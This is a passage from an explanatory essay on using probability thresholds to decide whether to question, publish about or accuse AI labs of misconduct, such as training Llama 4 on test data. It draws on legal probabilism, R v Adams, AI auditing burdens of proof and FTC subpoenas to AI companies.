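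Meta's denial barely changes this, like the denials from Anthropic and Huawei in earlier cases. LeCun's interview is slight evidence in Meta's favor. "Fudged" could cover both accusations, but the explanation he gave was about different versions. If Meta had trained on test data, and there was a 30% chance that he would have known and mentioned it, then his not mentioning it has a likelihood ratio of 0.70, which lowers the probability from 35% to 27%. The 30% estimate is not higher because he was distant from the project.

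No admission, document or inspection seems to have settled the accusation about test data. Because Meta published the model's weights, outsiders could still run a test like the one suggested for FrontierMath, comparing the model's scores on the old questions with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty. But a gap would not show whether anyone had put the answers in the training data on purpose.

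## Deciding whether to ask, publish or accuse

The estimates above put the chance that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test data at about 27%. A journalist with a figure like that could drop the story, ask Meta for an explanation, publish the odd results or accuse the company of cheating. The right choice depends on the probability and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The threshold for an accusation

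Let p be the probability that an accusation is true. Let F be the cost of a false accusation, meaning how much worse it is to accuse an innocent lab than to leave it alone. Let M be the cost of a missed one, meaning how much worse it is to leave a guilty lab alone than to accuse it. The expected cost of accusing is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of staying silent is p × M. Accusing is the better choice if

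(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

**p > F / (F + M)**

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as failing to make a true one, the probability of wrongdoing needed to justify an accusation is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. John Kaplan, a legal scholar, applied decision theory to trials in a similar way in 1968.

The posterior odds must exceed F/M, which is 4 here. An accusation that starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 36 to reach 80%. In the earlier example of a score gap and a model that recites test questions, an investigator who mistakenly treated the two overlapping clues as independent would have multiplied their likelihood ratios, got 36 and felt entitled to accuse the lab. The correct probability was 43%. If M is one unit, accusing at that probability has an expected loss of 0.57 × 4, or about 2.3 units, compared with 0.43 for staying silent.

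Nobody can measure F and M precisely. A false accusation hurts the lab's staff, misleads customers and makes it easier for companies to dismiss the next warning, which may be true. A missed breach leaves people relying on a product that may be unsafe. If a lab seems about to release a dangerous model, and missing a breach would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%. But accusers have a reason to underestimate F, because the lab suffers most of the harm from a false accusation while the accuser gets the credit for a scoop, so it helps to write down the ratio of F to M before the evidence comes in.

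### Smaller steps need less evidence

Accusing a lab is only one way an investigator can act on a suspicion. The same formula gives a threshold for each possible step if F is the harm from taking that step against an innocent lab and M is the harm from not taking it against a guilty one. The ratios of F to M here are invented.

| Step | F to M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the lab a private question | 1 to 19 | 5% |
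| Request records | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Publish an anomaly without blaming anyone | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Accuse the lab of a breach | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Accuse the lab of deceit | 19 to 1 | 95% |

An innocent lab can answer a private question in a few minutes, but a request for records may take it several days. An accusation of deceit needs the most evidence because it can damage people's reputation for honesty, and a later correction seldom repairs that damage completely.

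The threshold applies to the probability of the specific claim being made. In the first example of the suspicious test scores, training on the answers was 90% likely, deliberate cheating 40%, and deliberate cheating followed by a cover-up 20%. An investigator with those figures could report that the model had probably trained on the answers and ask for records of how the answers got into the training data, but should not accuse anyone of deliberate cheating.

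Before publishing an anomaly, an investigator should consider how likely it is to be real, as well as how likely it is to indicate misconduct, because readers will take the anomaly as fact. A 33% probability of misconduct may justify reporting that a model's scores fell overnight, but only if the investigator is nearly certain that they fell. The report should also give the innocent explanations, because readers will otherwise assume misconduct.

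Asking a lab privately before accusing it usually takes little effort and can prevent a mistaken accusation. Upstage produced its training records a day after a rival's chief executive publicly accused it of copying, so a private request might have spared both companies the dispute. But a private question may also prompt a guilty lab to delete files, or reveal which employee has been talking. The investigator should therefore save transcripts and dated test results first, and avoid asking about a detail that only one person could have known.

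### Choosing the next inquiry

Further inquiry is most useful when its possible answers would move the probability across a threshold. Suppose an investigator is sure that a lab trained its model on the answers to a test, and thinks there is a 40% chance that someone added them deliberately. If the threshold for accusing is 80%, the best choice for now is not to accuse. The expected loss from that choice is 0.40, taking the loss from failing to make a true accusation (M) as 1 and the loss from making a false one (F) as 4.

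The table compares four inquiries using invented probabilities. "Guilty answer" means a result that points towards deliberate cheating. The last column is based on an investigator who accuses the lab only if the new probability exceeds 80%.

| Next inquiry | Chance of a guilty answer if deliberate | If accidental | Probability after a guilty answer | After any other answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
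| Test the model on more questions | 95% | 95% | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Ask the lab for a comment | 5% | 0% | 100% | 39% | 0.38 |
| Interview an engineer | 73% | 8.8% | 85% | 16% | 0.32 |
| See the record of who added the file | 70% | 2% | 96% | 17% | 0.17 |

There is a 28% chance (0.40 × 0.70) that the lab cheated and the file record reveals it, a 12% chance that it cheated and the record doesn't reveal it, and a 1.2% chance (0.60 × 0.02) that it is innocent but the record looks bad. With a false accusation weighted at 4 and missed cheating at 1, the expected loss is 0.012 × 4 + 0.12, or about 0.17. Without the record it would be 0.40, so requesting the record is worth up to 0.23 units of effort and goodwill.

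More testing, however precise, is worth nothing here because scores can't show intent. Investigators often do it anyway because they don't need anyone's permission. The calculation also assumes that the lab will hand over the record. If the lab might refuse, asking is worth less, and a refusal is a clue to weigh like any other silence.

Courts sometimes make a similar calculation before ordering an expensive search. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case, the judge had a sample of backup tapes restored to see how useful the emails on them were. The judge then allowed a larger restoration and made the employee who had asked for it pay part of the cost.

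### Whether a high probability is enough

The threshold formula treats a standard of proof as a probability to exceed, a view philosophers call legal probabilism. Many of them think it is incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, one of the main objections comes from imaginary cases by Charles Nesson, L. Jonathan Cohen and Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which statistics show that a defendant is probably liable but finding the defendant liable still seems wrong.

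*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a well-known example. A bus injures someone, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. A court would accept this as evidence. Suppose instead that there is no witness, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Most people would not hold it liable on that basis, although the probability is the same.

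Thomson argued that the difference is causal. The witness says "blue" because of the bus that was there, whereas the company's market share has no causal connection with the accident. Enoch and colleagues argued that the verdict should depend on the truth. If another company's bus had caused the injury, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would still be 70%. They call this dependence on the truth "sensitivity", which is different from the sensitivity of a test.

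Bayes' rule can represent the difference between the witness's report and the market share. If half the buses in the area are blue, the report has a likelihood ratio of 70/30 and raises the probability that the bus was blue from 50% to 70%. The market share sets the prior odds at 70 to 30, and with no further evidence the likelihood ratio is 1. Both cases end at 70%, so the posterior probability alone can't distinguish them.

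The same thing could happen with AI companies. Suppose an unidentified web crawler overloads a small website, and one lab runs 85% of the crawlers active that night. This passes the 80% threshold, but an accusation would rest entirely on how many crawlers the lab runs. It would also give the lab little reason to run them carefully, since people would blame it either way. Enoch and colleagues used a similar argument about incentives to explain why courts might avoid relying on statistics alone.

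The philosophers who proposed the sensitivity account do not think it settles what the law should do. In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher (2015) use it to explain why statistical evidence is inferior. But in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and co-authors warn against "knowledge-fetishism", the idea that courts should care, for its own sake, whether a verdict counts as knowledge. If one procedure convicts fewer innocent people than another, it would be strange to reject it because its verdicts were less like knowledge.

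For accusations against labs, a reasonable compromise is to require that the probability exceed the threshold even at the low end of the prior range. With a range of 1% to 30%, meeting an 80% threshold requires a likelihood ratio of at least 396, so the case must rest mostly on evidence about that lab. This would rule out the accusation about the crawler. It would also rule out some true accusations, but it avoids blaming a company for what its industry usually does.

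### Cohen's conjunction problem

Cohen's objection concerns claims with several parts. In a civil case, the plaintiff may have to prove two things, each on the balance of probabilities. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. On a probabilistic view, the plaintiff has apparently failed to prove the case despite proving each part of it.

Lazic (2026) replies in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* that the law requires each part to meet the standard, so nobody needs to calculate the joint probability. Lazic adds that if the court compares the two sides' explanations, the plaintiff wins, because the combined odds are (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), or 5.4 to 1.

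The second reply works only if the defendant's explanation is that both parts are false. The ratio of 5.4 compares the 49% chance that both are true with the 9% chance that both are false, and leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is true. A headline that says a lab trained on the test answers and lied about it is wrong if either part is wrong, so it has a 49% chance of being right. For an accusation with three independent parts to be 80% likely, each part has to be about 93% likely. It is usually better to publish the parts separately, with a probability for each.

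### *R v Adams*

In the 1990s, English judges had to decide whether jurors should use Bayes' rule themselves. Denis Adams stood trial for rape, and the only evidence against him was a DNA match. The prosecution said one person in 200 million would match by chance. The defence said the figure might be one in 20 million or even one in two million. The victim had described a man in his twenties and did not pick out Adams, who was 37, at an identity parade. His girlfriend said he had been with her that night.

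The defence called Peter Donnelly, a statistician, to show the jury how to combine the evidence. Some assumed figures show why this mattered. Suppose 200,000 men could have committed the crime. Suppose also that the failed identification is one-ninth as likely if Adams was guilty as if he was innocent, and the alibi is half as likely. Without the DNA match, the odds of guilt are about 1 to 3.6 million.

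| Chance of a random match | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 36% |

The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they did not want to use Bayes' rule. At the retrial, experts from both sides helped prepare a questionnaire on which jurors could enter their own probabilities. The second jury also convicted him. The Court of Appeal rejected his second appeal and strongly criticised the use of Bayes' rule in jury trials.

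The court preferred judges to describe a match by the number of people who would share it. If one person in 20 million matches, about two or three others in Britain should too, and the jury must decide from the other evidence whether the defendant is the culprit. This is still probabilistic reasoning, but it makes the prosecutor's fallacy much harder to commit. A reporter can use the same method by writing that 38 innocent releases in every 1,000 would show the same clue. But counts don't reveal errors in the match probability. The 1 in 200 million figure did not allow for close relatives, and nobody tested Adams's half-brother, who was in his twenties.

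### Relative plausibility

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who study the law of evidence, think that juries compare explanations rather than estimate probabilities. In their relative plausibility theory, jurors ask whether one side's explanation is sufficiently more plausible than the other's, considering how coherent each is, how much of the evidence it covers and how many unlikely assumptions it needs. Allen and Pardo object that the numbers in a Bayesian calculation are "literally just made up by the decision maker".

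Lazic, borrowing a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, thinks the two sides are answering questions at different levels. A computational-level description specifies what task a system performs, such as sorting numbers from low to high. An algorithmic-level description specifies how to perform it, for example by repeatedly swapping neighbouring numbers. On this account, relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory provides a consistent way to do it. Showing that jurors don't calculate probabilities is therefore not an argument against probability theory, just as showing that someone sorts cards by eye is not an argument against a sorting program.

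A 1946 result by the physicist Richard Cox links the two. Cox showed that degrees of plausibility can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability if they are numbers that follow a few rules, such as not depending on the order in which someone considers the evidence. Relative plausibility then becomes the posterior odds.

Lazic also shows how probability can handle considerations that Allen and Pardo emphasise. An investigator can weigh related evidence together instead of item by item, and penalise an explanation that needs several unconnected people to have acted together. For gaps in the evidence, Lazic suggests discounting the likelihood ratio:

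discounted ratio = (likelihood ratio)^c

where c is 1 if the evidence is complete and closer to 0 if much of it is missing. With a prior of 10% and a ratio of 100, the probability of guilt is 92%. If c is 0.5, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability to 53%. The choice of c is a judgement, as Lazic acknowledges, but it is a useful way to test whether an accusation depends on records that nobody has seen.

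The argument shows that the two theories can be compatible. It does less to answer the complaint about invented numbers, because Cox's result makes a person's probabilities consistent but doesn't make them accurate. Lazic also suggests that prior odds of 1 to 1 may often be appropriate, but they would be too harsh a starting point for most accusations against labs.

Comparing only two explanations can make one look likely when it is probably false. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone at a lab added test answers deliberately, a 10% chance that a web crawler collected them, and a 50% chance that a contractor included them by mistake. An investigator who considers only the first two will think deliberate cheating is 80% likely, because it is four times as likely as the crawler. Lazic asks the defence to offer a specific alternative and not just deny guilt. An outside investigator shouldn't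 rely on the lab to supply one, because an innocent lab may not know what happened.

### Who should have to prove what

Accusers normally bear the burden of proof, which is hard on outsiders because the lab holds most of the evidence. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that a company complies with the rules, the company has no reason to volunteer evidence, but if the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. In their slides, *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, they add that the false-positive rate an auditor allows measures society's tolerance for wrongly abandoning the presumption.

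Suppose a rule requires a model to fail fewer than 5% of safety prompts, and an auditor tries 20 prompts without seeing a failure. A model that fails 5% of the time would produce this result 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the auditor can't conclude from the test that the model complies or that it doesn't. The company passes if it is presumed compliant until shown otherwise, but fails if it has to demonstrate compliance. With 60 prompts and no failures, that probability is 4.6%, so the company would pass under either presumption if we accept a 5% chance of passing a model that breaks the rule. But the company has a reason to allow the extra 40 prompts only if it has to demonstrate compliance, because otherwise it has already passed.

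*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in court cases where the claimant has the burden of proof and the company has the records. The claimant can't justify a request for evidence without details that only the evidence would provide, and the company needn't hand anything over until the claimant does. The paper calls the result the privatisation of proof, because private companies end up controlling what courts can learn. It identifies seven advantages that companies usually have: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

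Two American courts disagreed about whether a defendant could see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused access, partly because published studies had assessed the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted it, pointing out that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies. The defence could also cite a similar program, where a code inspection had found an undocumented design choice that exaggerated the likelihood of guilt.

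Access to a lab's data can fail to help even when a court allows it. In the copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI gave the newspaper's side two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching, the results on one machine disappeared. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspaper's side had used the machine. OpenAI later did more of the searching itself, looking for web addresses and six-word sequences. These searches would miss paraphrased articles and many republished ones, so finding nothing would be only moderate evidence that the articles weren't in the data.

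#### A test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for requests for more access. The court first asks whether the claimant could prove the claim with existing access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. If either is true, more access is pointless and the test ends.

Second, the court compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. It should favour the request if

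requested benefit / requested risk ≥ minimum benefit / minimum risk

The benefit is what the claimant would otherwise spend to get equivalent access, and the risk is the company's expected loss from granting it. Suppose the minimum is a search of the training data, which would save the claimant $4 million and expose the company to an expected loss of $1 million, a ratio of 4. A request that adds crawling logs has a benefit of $10 million and a risk of $2 million, so its ratio is 5 and it passes. A demand for the whole dataset has a benefit of $60 million and a risk of $30 million, so its ratio is 2 and it fails.

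Third, the company can offer an alternative that serves the claimant equally well, such as a supervised search. It can even withhold the records and accept an adverse inference, meaning the court may assume the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case. An adverse inference is good evidence only to the extent that an innocent company would have disclosed the records. Beyond that, it is a penalty that may encourage disclosure.

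The second part measures the wrong benefit, because the cost of reproducing a record doesn't show how much it would prove. A log entry naming the person who added a file might be inexpensive to reproduce and still decide the case. A court could do better by asking how much each record's possible contents would change the odds. The test also relies on risk estimates that come mostly from the company.

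A fairer arrangement would divide the burden between the accuser and the lab. The accuser should have to make the whole case for a public accusation, because a false one does so much harm. But once the evidence meets the lower threshold for requesting records, the lab should have to produce those it can easily supply or explain why it can't. Laws that require labs to publish information, such as California's SB 53, already shift some of that burden to them.

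### Trade secrets and harassment

Companies have serious objections to opening their records. Rivals could learn how a lab trains its models. Logs contain customers' private conversations, as OpenAI argued when it resisted preserving its logs in the newspaper lawsuit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors.

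Easy access would also encourage harassment. A competitor could make an accusation just to see a rival's files, and a campaign group could overwhelm a small lab with requests. Even honest investigators would impose many useless searches. In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, ten of the 14 alarms were false, so a rule that made labs open their files after every alarm would mostly burden innocent labs. American courts limit requests for evidence to what is proportionate, partly to prevent such "fishing expeditions". However, Cen and colleagues note that rich companies can use the same rule to hide evidence by claiming it is too expensive to produce.

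These are good reasons for controlling who sees the records, but weaker reasons for letting nobody see them. The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act both let officials obtain confidential information but require them to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gives a team from METR "employee-like access" and lets METR publish the results of its risk assessments, so outsiders get a conclusion from someone who has seen the evidence. But Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement, so this is no substitute for an evaluator that a lab can't refuse.

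### Bodies that can compel records

In the United States, one such body is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In November 2023, it voted 3–0 to authorise compulsory demands for documents, information and testimony in AI investigations for ten years. Courts can enforce these demands, and a company that ignores one may face contempt charges, according to the National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*. The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers.

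The FTC began a broader inquiry in 2026. On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that an agency official had confirmed it. Two weeks later, the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC doesn't appear to have published the demands, and its 2023 resolution covers nonpublic investigations.

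Most of what outsiders know about the contents of the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Maria Curi of Axios (2026). Each demand reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

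The FTC's demands for records are weak evidence of wrongdoing. The summer's incidents were already public, and an agency would probably have investigated them whether or not the companies had broken the law. The records could be much more informative, because the FTC could compare marketing claims with internal accounts of the same incidents and find out whether the companies misled customers about safety, which no outsider can do. But the FTC's legal test is whether conduct was unfair or deceptive to consumers, and a lab could be reckless without deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly.

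The power to demand records can also pressure watchdogs. The inquiry includes METR, which outsiders rely on for independent evaluations. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, so critics may question whether politics influences the choice of targets. Lawsuits can also lead to court-ordered disclosure. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

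An investigator whose suspicion is too weak to publish can still take it to a regulator. A confidential tip harms an innocent lab much less than a public accusation does, so the evidence needed is closer to what would justify a request for records.

### Keeping a written record

Before contacting the lab, an investigator should write down the reasoning so that a critic can check it. Lazic's procedure is a good starting point. The investigator asks a precise question, sets out at least two rival explanations, collects the evidence, estimates how much more probable that evidence is under one explanation than another, and combines the result with the prior odds. An investigator who accuses a lab should also record which pieces of evidence share a source, how the lab replied, and what evidence would change the conclusion.

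This record uses the earlier estimates for Llama 4.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Meta trained Llama 4 on test data. Whether anyone did so deliberately is a separate claim. |
| Rival explanation | Meta chose its best version for each test, and faulty software weakened the outside results. |
| Prior range | 1% to 30%, with a middle estimate of 10%. Basis: judgement, with research on corporate fraud as a rough guide. |
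| Likelihood ratios | Special version 2, lower rank 1, outside results 1.2, anonymous post 2, LeCun's interview 0.70. Basis: judgement, with no counts from known cases. |
| Shared sources | The special version explains the lower rank and part of the weak results. The anonymous author had read about those results. |
| Lab's reply | A Meta vice president called the claim "simply not true". Ratio close to 1. |
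| Result | Combined ratio 3.4. Probability 27%, with a range of 3% to 59%. |
| Decision | Ask Meta for records. Do not accuse it of training on test data. |
| What would change it | A comparison of the model's scores on the old questions and on new ones of equal difficulty. |

The basis for each ratio matters because a ratio from 100 known cases deserves more confidence than a guess. A reader who disagrees with a guess can replace it and recalculate. It also helps if a colleague estimates the ratios before seeing the investigator's figures. If the lab replies with records instead of a denial, the investigator should add a line for them and leave the earlier lines unchanged, so that readers can see what changed.

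The last entry can include a forecast. If the comparison were as informative as the one proposed for FrontierMath, a large gap would have a likelihood ratio of about 16 and raise the middle estimate from 27% to 86%. The estimate that starts from the lowest prior would rise to only 35%. If the gap were large, a cautious investigator would publish it along with the record, and ask Meta how the answers got into the training data before accusing anyone. If there were no gap, the middle estimate would fall to 8%, and the investigator should publish that result too.
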